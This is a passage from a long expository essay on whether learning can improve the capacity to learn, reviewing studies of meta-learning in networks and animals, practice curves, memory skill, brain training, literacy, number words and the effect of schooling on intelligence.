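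To test the idea, the team trained an artificial network in this way and then froze w. The frozen network could still learn which of two options was rewarded more often in each new problem, about as efficiently as standard learning algorithms. Like people, it learned faster when the rewards were shifting rapidly than when they were steady. Its learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 used to train it.

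In a version of Harlow's task with pictures on a simulated screen, networks went from learning gradually to learning in one trial, and their learning curves looked much like the monkeys'. Those curves average only the 14 of 50 networks that reached the best performance. The proposed mechanism can produce learning to learn, but most of the networks in these simulations did not reach that level.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson predicted that disrupting dopamine signals during early training would prevent animals from learning to use a task's structure in their choices. They also predicted that disabling the prefrontal cortex would stop dopamine signals from reflecting that structure. The theory further implies that blocking synaptic change should impair an animal that is still learning a method but not one that already has it.

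Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested that last implication in mice. The mice licked one of two spouts for water, and the better spout changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, they learned to choose based on their recent rewards. In five mice, the researchers used light to block an enzyme needed to strengthen synapses, only in the orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal area above the eyes. They did this for three seconds after every choice in 30 sessions. These mice learned the strategy more slowly than five controls. Blocking the enzyme in five mice that were already expert did not measurably change their performance, but silencing the area's activity in other expert mice largely abolished their use of recent rewards.

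This is good evidence for two processes, a slow one that depends on synaptic change and another that depends on activity. The researchers did not alter dopamine, so the result does not show that dopamine drives the slow process. The block delayed learning without preventing it, so other brain areas or other kinds of synaptic change must contribute.

The role of dopamine is less certain. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) switched dopamine neurons on or off just as mice learned the outcome of a choice. Rewards strongly influenced the mice's next choice, but switching the neurons on or off had no effect on it. This fits the claim that trained animals learn from one trial to the next without dopamine changing their synapses. But the researchers reproduced their results with a model in which the cortex learned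 the task's structure by predicting what it would observe, while dopamine trained only the basal ganglia, a set of deeper structures. If that model is right, Wang and Kurth-Nelson were right about the fast learner but wrong that dopamine builds it.

More recent recordings show what changes in the brain as an animal acquires a method. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026), four rats foraged among three patches. Rewards at a patch became scarcer while a rat stayed there and recovered once it left. At first the rats stayed until the food ran out. After thousands of trials, they often made a short trip to a poorer patch and then returned to the best one, even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them. Single prefrontal neurons encoded value about as strongly late in training as early on. But after training, the joint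 activity of the population reset while the rat was still travelling to a new patch, before it could know whether food was there. This matches the two-speed account well, although the team recorded the activity without manipulating it.

If this account is broadly correct, it also explains why the gain from learning to learn does not have to compound. The slow process improves the fast one, but in the simulations nothing improves the slow process, whose rate stays at 0.00005. A brain that worked this way would learn each new method no faster than the last, unless something it had already learned carried over.

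### Schemas

Existing knowledge could provide such a carry-over. A schema is an organised body of knowledge into which new facts can fit. Someone who knows a city's layout can remember where a new café is after hearing the address once, while a newcomer has to learn the streets as well.

Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and Memory Consolidation*, built such a body of knowledge in rats. A rat received a flavoured pellet in a start box and could find more of that flavour by digging in one sand well in an arena. The rats took about a month to learn six flavour-well pairs. The researchers then added two new flavours, each with a new well. The rats learned these pairs after a single trial and, as Science News' *Rats take fast route to remembering* reports, remembered them for at least two weeks.

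New memories normally depend for weeks on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, before the cortex can hold them alone. More surprisingly, when Tse and colleagues removed the hippocampus 48 hours after the rats had learned the new pairs, the rats still remembered them. The existing map had apparently allowed the cortex to take over within two days. A follow-up by Tse, Takeuchi and colleagues, *Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex*, found that learning new pairs strongly switched on certain genes in part of the prefrontal cortex. *Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales* interprets the original result differently, suggesting that a new pair reopens the memory of the whole arena, which the brain then stores again with the pair included.

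In principle, schemas could form a loop in which each new fact enlarges the schema and makes room for more facts. But the rats' experiment immediately reached the same limit as Harlow's, because no animal can learn a pair in fewer than one trial. A schema also helps only with facts that fit it, so the month spent on the arena would not prepare a rat for Harlow's objects.

Schemas have mixed effects on learning facts that conflict with them. Once their rats had mastered the rule about changing odours, Maor and colleagues kept the same odours but rewarded only four of the eight. The rats kept making errors that followed the old rule, and they needed more trials to master the new one than four rats that had never learned the old rule. But the experienced rats learned the new rule faster if their orbitofrontal activity more clearly preserved the old one. In a separate experiment, disrupting the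 orbitofrontal cortex while rats learned their first rule made the second harder to learn. Old knowledge seems to do less harm when the brain keeps it distinct from the new.

Forming a schema may involve a trade-off with memory for particulars. *Hippocampal output suppresses orbitofrontal cortex schema cell formation* reports that cells responding to the common structure of different odour problems formed more readily in three rats with a silenced hippocampal output region than in three controls.

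### Teaching people how to study

People can learn a method from someone else instead of working it out over hundreds of problems. Schools have taught pupils to plan their study, test themselves and check whether they have understood a page before turning to the next. This checking is called metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

Such lessons improve results. *Effectiveness of learning strategy instruction on academic performance* (Donker, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) combined results from 95 school programmes and found an average benefit of 0.66 standard deviations over comparison groups. That would move an average pupil to about the 75th percentile of the comparison group. The benefit varied by subject, from 0.36 in reading comprehension to 1.25 in writing. It was smaller on tests that the researchers had not designed, so the gain in ordinary schoolwork is probably lower.

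The gains can last. De Boer, Donker and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term effects of metacognitive strategy instruction on student academic performance*, looked at 48 programmes that had tested pupils again later. The average effect was 0.50 at the end of the lessons and 0.63 at the follow-up. The rise could mean that pupils kept using the methods and benefiting from them, but it could also appear if researchers tended to follow up their more successful programmes.

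Learning skills carry over less well to new subjects. Hattie, Biggs and Purdie (1996), in *Effects of Learning Skills Interventions on Student Learning*, reviewed 51 studies and recommended teaching anything beyond simple memory tricks within the subject where pupils will use it. The best-known claim of wider benefits comes from Philip Adey and Michael Shayer, who gave English pupils special science lessons that emphasised metacognition. Two or three years later, some groups did better in national examinations in mathematics and English as well as science. But a large trial for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, found no benefit from an updated version of the lessons, even in science.

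A narrower method can carry over to new material, at least briefly. Ariel and Karpicke (2018), in *Improving self-regulated learning with a retrieval practice intervention*, told some students to recall each foreign word correctly three times before dropping it. These students remembered more than students given no advice, and a week later they used the same method on new words without a reminder. The instruction made them better at learning vocabulary, so it passes the test of whether a gain increases the capacity to improve. But the method came from psychologists, and remembering more words did not obviously help the students find an even better one.

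### Is there a third level?

Learning a fact is one level of improvement, and learning a method that makes facts easier to learn is the next. A third would be getting better at finding such methods. An experienced pianist who can learn a new piece much faster than a beginner, for example, has reached the second level but not yet the third.

No known experiment has shown this in people. Studies of study skills compare pupils who were taught a method with pupils who were not, but none measures whether the trained pupils find the next method faster on their own, so r remains unmeasured for human learning methods.

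The closest case may be a 1960 study that Medin mentions in passing. Takemura gave three monkeys 168 problems in which only colour distinguished the objects, and then problems in which only shape did. On the shape problems, the monkeys' second choices were at first no better than chance, so they had not simply carried the method over. But they formed the new learning set faster than the first. On a generous reading, the monkeys had become quicker at acquiring a method. However, the shape problems may have been easier, or part of the old method may have survived and been slow to reappear.

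Machine learning researchers have deliberately built three levels. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) uses simulated evolution to produce networks that can learn new tasks, each of which itself requires some learning. One of these tasks, judging whether two stimuli match, is equivalent to a version of Harlow's puzzle with only two trials. However, the top level, evolution, acts on the networks from outside, so a network that learns well does not improve the evolutionary process.

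A direct test in people would take a long time but would need only ordinary methods. Researchers could teach one group a good study method, give a second group the same hours of ordinary lessons, and then give both groups an unfamiliar kind of material for which a different method works best. If the trained group discovered that method in fewer hours, researchers could test both groups on another kind of material to see whether the advantage grew, stayed the same or shrank. The material would have to be hard enough that nobody mastered it in one trial.

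## Practice, plateaus and the limits of transfer

Typing, mental arithmetic and similar skills take hundreds or thousands of attempts to master, so they allow many rounds of improvement, while Harlow's puzzles allowed only one. In most of these skills the gains shrink with practice, whereas they should grow with each attempt if practice made people better at improving.

### The shape of practice

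On many tasks, the time T that an attempt takes falls with the number of attempts N roughly as

T = aN^(−b),

where a is the time of the first attempt and b measures how quickly practice pays off. Psychologists call this the power law of practice. Suppose a puzzle takes someone 60 seconds at first and b is 0.5. She gets down to 30 seconds on the 4th attempt, 20 seconds on the 9th and 10 seconds on the 36th. Cutting the time from 30 to 20 seconds takes 5 more attempts, but cutting it from 20 to 10 takes 27, and getting to 5 seconds takes another 108. If b were 0.25, she would not reach 10 seconds until attempt 1,296.

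In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) attributed the slowdown to the way people combine small patterns into larger units, called chunks. One of their tasks had 1,023 possible signals, one for each pattern that ten lights can make with at least one on. A chunk for two neighbouring lights is useful every few trials, while a chunk for all ten saves more time but comes up only about once in a thousand trials.

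The power law has a rival, the exponential. Both describe a learner who starts with some excess time, d, above her fastest possible time, m:

power: T = m + dN^(−b)

exponential: T = m + de^(−cN).

A learner on an exponential curve stays equally able to improve but has less left to gain, while a learner on a power curve gets worse at improving. On an exponential curve with c = 0.05, every attempt removes about 5 per cent of the remaining excess. On a power curve with b = 0.5, an attempt removes about 5 per cent around the tenth trial but only 0.5 per cent around the hundredth.

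Early studies favoured the power law, but they averaged many people together. If each person improves exponentially but at a different rate, quick learners supply most of the early improvement and slow learners most of the late improvement, so the average looks like a power curve. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by fitting curves to individuals in 17 data sets. Some form of exponential fitted best in 15 of them, and the ordinary power law fitted best in none.

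In 13 of the 17, the best curve also had a slow start. People who have to check sums such as F + 9 = O begin by counting through the alphabet, and only later do they simply remember the answer. Evans and colleagues allow for this with an extra number, τ:

T = m + d(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(cN)).

With τ = 4, an early attempt removes a share of the excess only about a fifth as large as a late attempt does, so here the learner's capacity to improve does rise with practice. The formula gives the same S-shaped curve as growth with p = 1 under a ceiling, where ability increases its own growth until it nears the ceiling. This match does not establish that feedback produces the curve, because a switch from counting to remembering would produce it too, and a person can make that switch only once for each sum.

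She might make other switches later. Delaney, Reder and Staszewski, in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, argue that the power law applies separately to each strategy a person uses. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) looked for changes of strategy in 25,280 learning curves from Lumosity, a commercial brain-training programme whose owner employed Hardy. Each curve covered a player's first 500 scores on one game. After allowing for noise, a single power curve explained 86 per cent of the variation, and a chain of separate power curves, usually two or three, explained 91 per cent. Chains of exponential curves did almost as well, so the breaks mattered more than the exact shape of the curves between them.

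These records are long enough to give a rough idea of feedback over several rounds. Later pieces generally led to higher scores. But among players whose curves had four pieces, the level each piece was approaching rose only slightly after the first, and the later pieces climbed more slowly. The pieces did not get noticeably shorter either. If each piece is a new strategy, finding one did not help players find the next one sooner, as a third level of learning would require it to. However, Donner and Hardy inferred the strategies from the scores and did not ask the players what they were doing.

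### Why people stop improving

A learner can stop improving while she is still practising, and one reason is forgetting. Someone who learns 20 new words a day and forgets 1 per cent of the words she knows each day levels off at 20/0.01 = 2,000 words, when she forgets as many as she learns. Learning 40 words a day would double the plateau, but she would have to keep up that pace to stay there. Halving the rate of forgetting would also double it, with no extra daily work, so a better method of remembering would help her more than a burst of effort.

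Forgotten skills are often easy to recover. *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets* (Kumar, Benjamin and colleagues, 2022) analyzed five years of data from 39,157 people playing two Lumosity games. Players relearned rapidly even after breaks of more than two years. A plateau that comes from forgetting may therefore understate how much a person has retained.

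Similar memories can interfere with one another and hold people back even when nothing has faded. A teacher who has learned the names of thirty classes may call a pupil by the name of someone who sat in the same seat years ago. Each addition to a crowded subject makes the next one a little harder to keep apart from the rest. In the growth equation, k would therefore fall as knowledge rises. Schemas have the opposite effect when new facts fit them, and it is unclear which effect is larger in most subjects that people learn.

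People also level off because they settle for a method that is good enough. Changing methods is costly at first. In Donner and Hardy's data, scores dropped immediately after 78 per cent of the breaks between pieces, although the new curve overtook the old one within 50 exercises in more than 80 per cent of cases. A player who judged a new method by her first few results would often have gone back to the old one. (Experts have a related problem, since a familiar solution can keep them from noticing a better one.)

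Evans and colleagues note that plateaus tend to disappear in experiments that let learners rest and teach them the best strategy at the start. Since instruction does not prevent forgetting, this suggests that tiredness and poor methods cause many of the plateaus that people take for limits. This is weaker evidence about a thirty-year career, in which forgetting and interference have much longer to build up.

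### From 7 digits to 79

The best-known case of someone who broke through an apparent limit is Steve Faloon, a student whom psychologists call S.F. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, the psychologist Anders Ericsson recalls that he and his colleague William Chase recruited Faloon to repeat an old study in which students had improved their memory for digits, and this time to watch how they did it. Faloon seemed a typical undergraduate and was also a very good long-distance runner.

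*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that one participant, S.F., increased his digit span from 7, which is average, to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and S.F. tried to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake.

*Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes how S.F. increased his digit span. At first he repeated the digits to himself. Then he tried setting aside the first few in groups of three, which brought him to 8 or 9 digits, and on the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped past 10. He had started to hear the digits as running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added dates and ages for digits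 that could not be times, so 896 became the age of a very old man, 89.6. Within 100 sessions he could code 95 per cent of what he heard.

Before he had invented other categories, the researchers tested whether his span depended on the codes by giving him lists that contained no possible running times. His span fell by about 20 per cent, and it rose by more than 25 per cent when every group could be a running time.

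S.F. could not have reached 79 digits with codes alone, because he also had to recall them in order. Another student invented a similar code based on dates and times of day, but she tried to hold all the codes in mind at once. She improved as quickly as S.F. at first, then stalled at about 18 digits, or four coded groups, and gave up after about 100 hours. S.F. decided how to divide each list before he heard it. He put digits into groups of three or four, combined the groups into larger sets, and eventually combined those sets too. Each group had a place in this plan, so he could find it by going through the places in order.

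S.F.'s short-term memory does not seem to have grown. He almost never put more than four digits in a group, or more than four groups in a set, and his span for consonants did not increase. Chase and Ericsson concluded that people can reliably hold only three or four items in short-term memory, however much they practise. When S.F. recited the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he lost only the last few digits, because he had already stored the rest in long-term memory.

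S.F. changed his content but not his architecture, and his case supports both sides of the argument about self-improvement. He worked around an architectural limit to increase his digit span more than tenfold, so such a limit need not cap what a person can do in a particular task. But he improved only with digits, whereas removing the limit itself would presumably have helped with letters too, and perhaps with reasoning.

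His progress also worked partly like a feedback loop. Grouping gave him places to put the codes, and the codes made larger plans worth having. But this was a series of different inventions, and he had made most of them in the first 100 hours. After that, he seems to have improved mainly by doing the same things faster. A second runner, D.D., later learned the system from the researchers and reached 68 digits in 286 sessions, compared with S.F.'s best of 82 in 264. D.D. had the method from the start but did not improve any faster overall, so most of the time probably went into practising the method rather than discovering it, though two people are too few to be sure.

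*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* concludes that with the right system "there is seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice". Neither runner had reached a limit when the training stopped, but the claim applies to one kind of material at a time. Other experts' memory is just as narrow. Chess masters who see a position from a real game for a few seconds can recall it almost perfectly, but they do poorly when the pieces are placed at random. In another experiment that Chase and Ericsson describe, people learned go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and stones. They then saw the same arrangement twice, once as a go position and once as a gomoku position, with the board rotated and the colours reversed between the two. They remembered almost twice as many of the stones that mattered in the game they thought they were looking at.

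### Can exercise raise intelligence?

S.F. practised one particular task. A more ambitious idea is to exercise working memory like a muscle, in the hope of raising fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This would be far transfer, in which practice improves performance on tasks that differ substantially from the ones practised. If it worked, it would be about as close to self-improvement as a person could get without surgery or drugs, since a better problem-solver might find better ways to train.

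In a 2008 study, Susanne Jaeggi, Martin Buschkuehl and colleagues had young adults practise a game called the dual n-back, in which a player watches a square move around a screen while hearing a series of letters. The player has to respond whenever the square's position or the letter matches the one from n steps earlier, and n increases as the player improves. They reported that people who trained for between 8 and 19 days gained more on tests of fluid intelligence than people who had not trained, and that those who trained longer gained more.

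The control group did nothing between the tests, which weakened the comparison. People who have just spent weeks on a demanding game may expect to do better and try harder. Thomas Redick and colleagues addressed this in a 2013 experiment by adding a group that practised a different task, searching for targets on a screen. After 20 sessions, the n-back players were much better at the n-back, but their intelligence scores had improved no more than those of either comparison group. Weng-Tink Chooi and Lee Thompson had also failed to find the effect a year earlier.

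Reviews that pool many experiments show a similar split. In 2015 Jacky Au, Jaeggi and colleagues combined 20 studies of n-back training in healthy adults and found an average benefit of 0.24 standard deviations in fluid intelligence, or three to four IQ points. A year later Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on working-memory training of all kinds. People improved on memory tasks that resembled the training, but the benefit for nonverbal reasoning was only about 0.05 standard deviations when the control group had done some other training.

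Among defenders, Au and Jaeggi's group pointed out that active and passive control groups had improved by about the same amount on the intelligence tests, so higher expectations do not obviously explain why studies with passive controls found larger benefits. This is a fair objection to the usual explanation, but it does not explain why the benefit nearly vanished in studies with active controls, the better design.

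Another reply is that training helps only those who improve substantially at the trained task. In a 2011 study by Jaeggi's group, only the children who made large gains in the training game also improved in reasoning. But the researchers grouped the children by their results after training, and those who improved at the game may have been more motivated or quicker to begin with. Melby-Lervåg and her colleagues found that studies with larger gains in working memory did not tend to show larger gains in other abilities.

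A third defence concedes that working-memory training fails but separates it from a lifetime of hard thinking. In the discussion below his *Old people are not very sharp, are they?*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire argues that the failure is little evidence on whether such a life keeps people sharp. Someone who does mathematics every day until she is 80 will still be good at mathematics, he says, even if she is bad at go. The pseudonymous writer gwern answers that programmes for older people have included many kinds of mental exercise, and asks what evidence could be more direct. He also complains that researchers treat each failure as a reason to try a new version of the training, so they never have to accept that it does not work.

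Lemire's reply is reasonable but limited. Schooling, which lasts for years and covers many subjects, does raise scores on intelligence tests. But S.F.'s case would lead us to expect skill to stay within the subject a person practises, and such skill is different from a general increase in the ability to learn. Even the more favourable estimate, 0.24 standard deviations, describes the gain from a single round, so it doesn't show whether that gain leads to further gains.

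### The ACTIVE trial

Advocates of brain training also point to its long-term effects on older people. The main evidence comes from ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), an American trial that recruited 2,802 people aged 65 or over in 1998 and 1999. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of training or to none. The memory group learned strategies for remembering words and stories, and the reasoning group practised finding the pattern in a series. The speed group practised visual search on a computer, which showed them more complex displays for shorter times as they improved.

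Each course had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes. The researchers randomly chose some of the people who completed at least eight sessions to have up to four more after 11 months and another four after 35 months. Immediately after the first course, 87 per cent of the speed group had reliably improved at what they had practised, compared with 74 per cent of the reasoning group and 26 per cent of the memory group. The gains in speed and reasoning were still measurable ten years later, which is impressive for so little training. However, they were gains in the abilities that people had practised, not far transfer.

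Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, used records from Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, to find out which participants were later diagnosed with dementia. They could follow 2,021 participants through the end of 2019. The table shows the ratio of each trained group's diagnosis rate to the untrained group's, adjusted for age, health and other differences. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

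| Group | Share diagnosed | Ratio to untrained group | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7% | 1 | – |
| Memory, everyone assigned | 44.8% | 0.85 | 0.70–1.02 |
| Reasoning, everyone assigned | 44.4% | 0.88 | 0.73–1.07 |
| Speed, everyone assigned | 43.6% | 0.87 | 0.72–1.05 |
| Speed, no extra sessions | 45.8% | 1.01 | 0.81–1.27 |
| Speed, with extra sessions | 39.8% | 0.75 | 0.59–0.95 |

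*Decades later, brain training lowers dementia risk* (Pease, 2026), the University of Florida's announcement, describes the result in the last row as a 25 per cent lower chance of diagnosis. That figure is the reduction in the rate of diagnosis over time. The share of people ever diagnosed was about 18 per cent lower, or nine percentage points.

This result is less secure than it first appears. The speed group as a whole did no better than the memory or reasoning groups, and none of the three differed clearly from the untrained group. The evidence for speed training comes from people who received extra sessions, and only those who had completed most of the first course were eligible. They may have been healthier or more conscientious than the average person in the untrained group. A fairer test compares eligible people who were randomly assigned to receive the extra sessions or not. In that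 comparison the ratio was 0.81, with a range of 0.66 to 1.00, a borderline result that chance might explain.

The registered analysis plan did not mention the extra sessions either. Coe and colleagues say they left them out by mistake, and the sessions had indeed been part of the trial from the beginning. One of the researchers, Karlene Ball, owns stock in the company that sells the speed training. Neither fact shows that the result is wrong, but an independent trial would be better evidence than another analysis of this one.

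The extra sessions support the defenders' argument that dose matters. Coe and colleagues suggest that either more training simply works better or the later sessions helped because they adapted to each person's improved ability. It would still be surprising if the first ten sessions had no effect on dementia but eight more cut the rate by a quarter. Even people who attended every session trained for less than 23 hours.

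If the protection is real, it is valuable, but it is not an increase in intelligence. The training might slow damage to the brain, or help people cope with the damage for longer before a doctor notices it. Either way, they would lose ability later without having gained any beyond what they had practised. They would have more years to learn, but there is no reason to expect them to learn faster.

ACTIVE's best evidence of a benefit in daily life may come from driving. Coe and colleagues note that people with speed training had a lower rate of at-fault collisions in the six years after the trial began. This transfer is useful but fairly near, since drivers have to watch several things at once and the speed group had practised doing that on a screen.

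## Schooling, literacy and other acquired tools of thought

Schoolchildren spend thousands of hours learning to read, write and count, far longer than S.F. spent practising memorising digits, and they use these skills in almost everything they learn afterwards. If experience can give people new mental mechanisms, rather than just more facts and better habits, schooling is a likely place to find them.

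### How reading changes the brain

Literate adults have a small region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words. This region, called the visual word form area, lies in nearly the same place in readers of every script. It cannot have evolved for reading because, as the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene points out, writing is too recent to have influenced human genes, and until the last century too few people could read. He thinks learning to read takes over brain tissue that already does something similar, a process he calls neuronal recycling.

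Most readers have also been to school, so comparing them with illiterate adults does not separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, separated the two by including people who had never gone to school but had learned to read as adults. They scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned late and 31 had learned as children at school. Eleven of the schooled readers came from a similar social background to the illiterate group. During the scans, participants watched for a star among pictures of faces, houses, tools and strings of letters, listened to speech, or followed simple instructions. The illiterate participants' brains responded to spoken instructions much as the readers' did, so inattention or confusion probably did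 not cause the other differences between the groups.

The better people read, the more strongly the word area responded to letters, and reading skill accounted for almost half of the variation in this response between people. In better readers, the part of the cortex that first receives visual signals also responded more to horizontal patterns, probably because lines of text are horizontal. In the planum temporale, which helps to process speech sounds, spoken sentences produced about twice as much activity in readers as in illiterate people. This fits earlier evidence that learning to read makes people aware of the separate sounds within a word.

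Nearly all of these effects appeared in the people who had learned to read as adults. The word area's response rose sharply between the illiterate group and the late readers, then levelled off, so even modest reading skill seems enough to establish this response. But the late readers used a wider set of regions on both sides of the brain and read more slowly.

Reading may also have a downside. The word area responded less to faces in schooled readers than in illiterate adults of similar background. The spots that responded most strongly to faces were unaffected, but the surrounding cortex responded more weakly. Dehaene and colleagues left open whether readers are any worse at recognising faces.

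In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school to track changes within individual brains, which comparisons between different people cannot show. A response to words emerged in cortex that had previously responded weakly to tools, while responses to other kinds of picture stayed largely stable. With only ten children, the details are uncertain, but the result suggests that reading mostly occupies cortex not yet specialized for another task.

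Learning to read changes the brain a lot, but it is hard to call the result a new architecture. In illiterate people, the word area already responds to faces and tools, so it seems to analyse shapes in general. Reading gives it new shapes to recognise and connects them to language. That falls short of the new computation Makin and Krakauer require for a change to count as reorganisation. Education also doesn't seem to add neurons where researchers have looked. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* describes a study that found no difference in the number of neurons in part of the hippocampus between men with up to four years of schooling and men with at least eight. Another study found more grey matter in late readers than in illiterate adults, but this could reflect extra branches and synapses on existing neurons.

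Reading helps with other learning, and it can also improve itself for a while, since reading more makes a child more fluent and fluency makes reading more rewarding. But once she reads about as fast as she can understand, getting faster brings little benefit.

### Number words and written numbers

The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon, have no exact number words. Frank, Everett and colleagues confirmed this in *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008) by asking adults to describe sets of one to ten spools of thread. When the researchers started with one spool and added more, everyone used *hói* for a single spool. When they started with ten and took spools away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word probably means something like "few", since a word for "one" would mean the same thing whatever order the sets were shown in.

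The researchers then asked 14 adults to lay out as many balloons as there were spools. The adults were right in 54 of 56 trials when they could see the spools in a row, and in 24 of 56 when an experimenter hid the row behind a folder. Nine of them also did the task with spools that went one by one into a cup, and were right in 12 of 36 trials. Their errors grew with the number of spools, as errors do when people estimate a quantity by eye.

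In an earlier study, Peter Gordon had found errors even in the easiest task, which suggested that people without number words might lack the idea of an exact quantity. Frank and colleagues suspect that the errors arose because he used batteries, which rolled around on an uneven surface. A person can match a visible row of spools without knowing the total, by putting one balloon beside each spool, but she has to understand that one balloon too many is wrong. The Pirahã evidently understood this. They lacked a way to remember an exact number once the spools were out of sight, and number words provide one.

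English speakers have number words, but they lose much of the benefit when they cannot use them. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson gave Americans the same kinds of task along with a verbal task that interfered with counting, and the Americans performed much like the Pirahã. Years of arithmetic had apparently given them a tool without changing their underlying sense of quantity.

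Americans and Pirahã differ in many other ways, so a comparison within one community is more convincing. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) tested 30 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia. According to MIT, half could count to somewhere between 6 and 20, and half to at least 40. As the sets grew larger, people switched from exact matching to estimating, and the point at which they switched depended on how far they could count.

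Written numbers reduce the load on memory in a similar way. To multiply 347 by 68 in her head, someone has to remember 2,776 (347 × 8) while she works out 20,820 (347 × 60), then add the two to get 23,596. On paper, she needs to remember only a digit or two at a time. S.F. needed hundreds of hours to get around the limits of short-term memory for digits, but a child can learn long multiplication at school and use it with any numbers. Like counting, written multiplication leaves working memory the same size, and its advantage disappears without the paper.

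A good notation can also help people invent a better one. Decimal fractions, for example, extend a system in which a digit's position already determines its value. This passes the test that one gain can help produce the next, but few people who benefit from a notation ever improve it. Most of them learn each new tool from a teacher.

### Learning to reason about beliefs

Learning a language might change how people think more deeply than learning number words does. The best evidence comes from Nicaragua, where special schools brought deaf children together from the late 1970s. Most had communicated with their families through homemade gestures. The first pupils combined these into a simple sign language, and younger children who came later made it richer. As a result, among deaf adults in Nicaragua, the earlier pupils had grown up with a less developed version of the language than the later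 ones.

*Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) compared eight signers from the first group with ten from the second. Scientific American describes the test, which required little language. In a series of pictures, two boys put a toy under a bed, and one of them moves it while the other is out of the room. Participants then chose the final picture, in which the returning boy looks either under the bed or in the new place. To choose correctly, they had to realise that he would act on a belief that was no longer true.

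In 2001, the first group generally failed false-belief tasks and seldom used signs for mental states, such as "know" and "think". The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* recounts that by 2003 some had learned more of these signs from younger people, and their scores had improved along with their language. They were already adults when they failed, so years of social experience had not been enough.

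Trouble with picture tests does not fully explain the failures. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) studied deaf adults who had never learned a conventional language. They could work out what another person saw, and they passed a test about a photograph that no longer matched a scene. That test has much the same logic as the test about beliefs, but they still failed when the outdated information was in someone's mind.

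How the language helps is less clear. It might supply words for beliefs, sentence structures such as "he thinks that the toy is under the bed", or just more conversation about other people. Pyers and Senghas could not single out one of these. Results elsewhere are also less consistent. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which sign language ability did not predict how well deaf young adults did on harder tests of this kind. A person may also keep track of others' beliefs to some extent in daily life and still fail the formal test.

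The new language may affect spatial thinking as well as beliefs. In *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition*, Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010) also compared the two groups of Nicaraguan signers, who had learned the language at the same age but about ten years apart. The researchers concluded that mature spatial thinking depends on learning particular kinds of spatial language.

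Some of the adults gained their new way of reasoning within two years, largely by talking to other people, so it counts as content, although it affects how they understand everyone they meet. The Nicaraguan case provides more evidence of better tools than most. Children learned a simple language and made it richer, and the people who had started it then benefited by learning from them. But no study has shown that understanding beliefs made any of them better at developing the language, so the loop may have run only once.

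### What a year of school adds

People with more schooling do better on intelligence tests, but people who do well on such tests also tend to stay at school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from studies that had tried to separate these two effects. The studies covered more than 600,000 people, and each used one of three designs.

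The first design uses people who took an intelligence test in youth and another much later, usually in middle or old age. It tests whether, among people with equal early scores, those who stayed in education longer did better on the second test. Controlling for the early score removes much of the difference in ability that existed before the extra schooling, but not all of it, because no test is perfectly accurate.

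Changes in the law provide a second kind of comparison. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Areas made the change at different times, and the timing did not depend on young men's ability. One study compared the men's scores when they entered military service and estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of school.

A third approach compares children born a few days apart, on either side of the cutoff date for starting school. They are almost the same age, but one may have had a full extra year of schooling. In an Israeli study of more than 12,000 children, a year of school raised test scores about twice as much as a year of age did.

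| What researchers compared | Average age at the later test | Gain per extra year of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| People with equal early scores | 63 | 1.20 IQ points |
| Areas before and after a change in the law | 48 | 2.06 IQ points |
| Children on either side of a school cutoff date | 10 | 5.23 IQ points |

The estimates differ partly because the designs measure different things. No known study has followed the children in the third group into adulthood, so their large gain could fade. The legal changes mainly affected people who would otherwise have left school early. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) gives several reasons why another year might help less for people who already have a long education, for example that they would otherwise be in mentally demanding jobs.

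*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) examines how measurement error can bias the first design. Suppose two 18-year-olds both score 110, but one of them usually scores 115 and was having a bad day. She is more likely than the other to go to university, and she will probably score nearer 115 next time, so university may seem to have raised her score by five points. The estimated benefit of higher education shrank when the model allowed for such errors. The evidence for earlier schooling is stronger because it does not depend on matching people by a single imperfect score.

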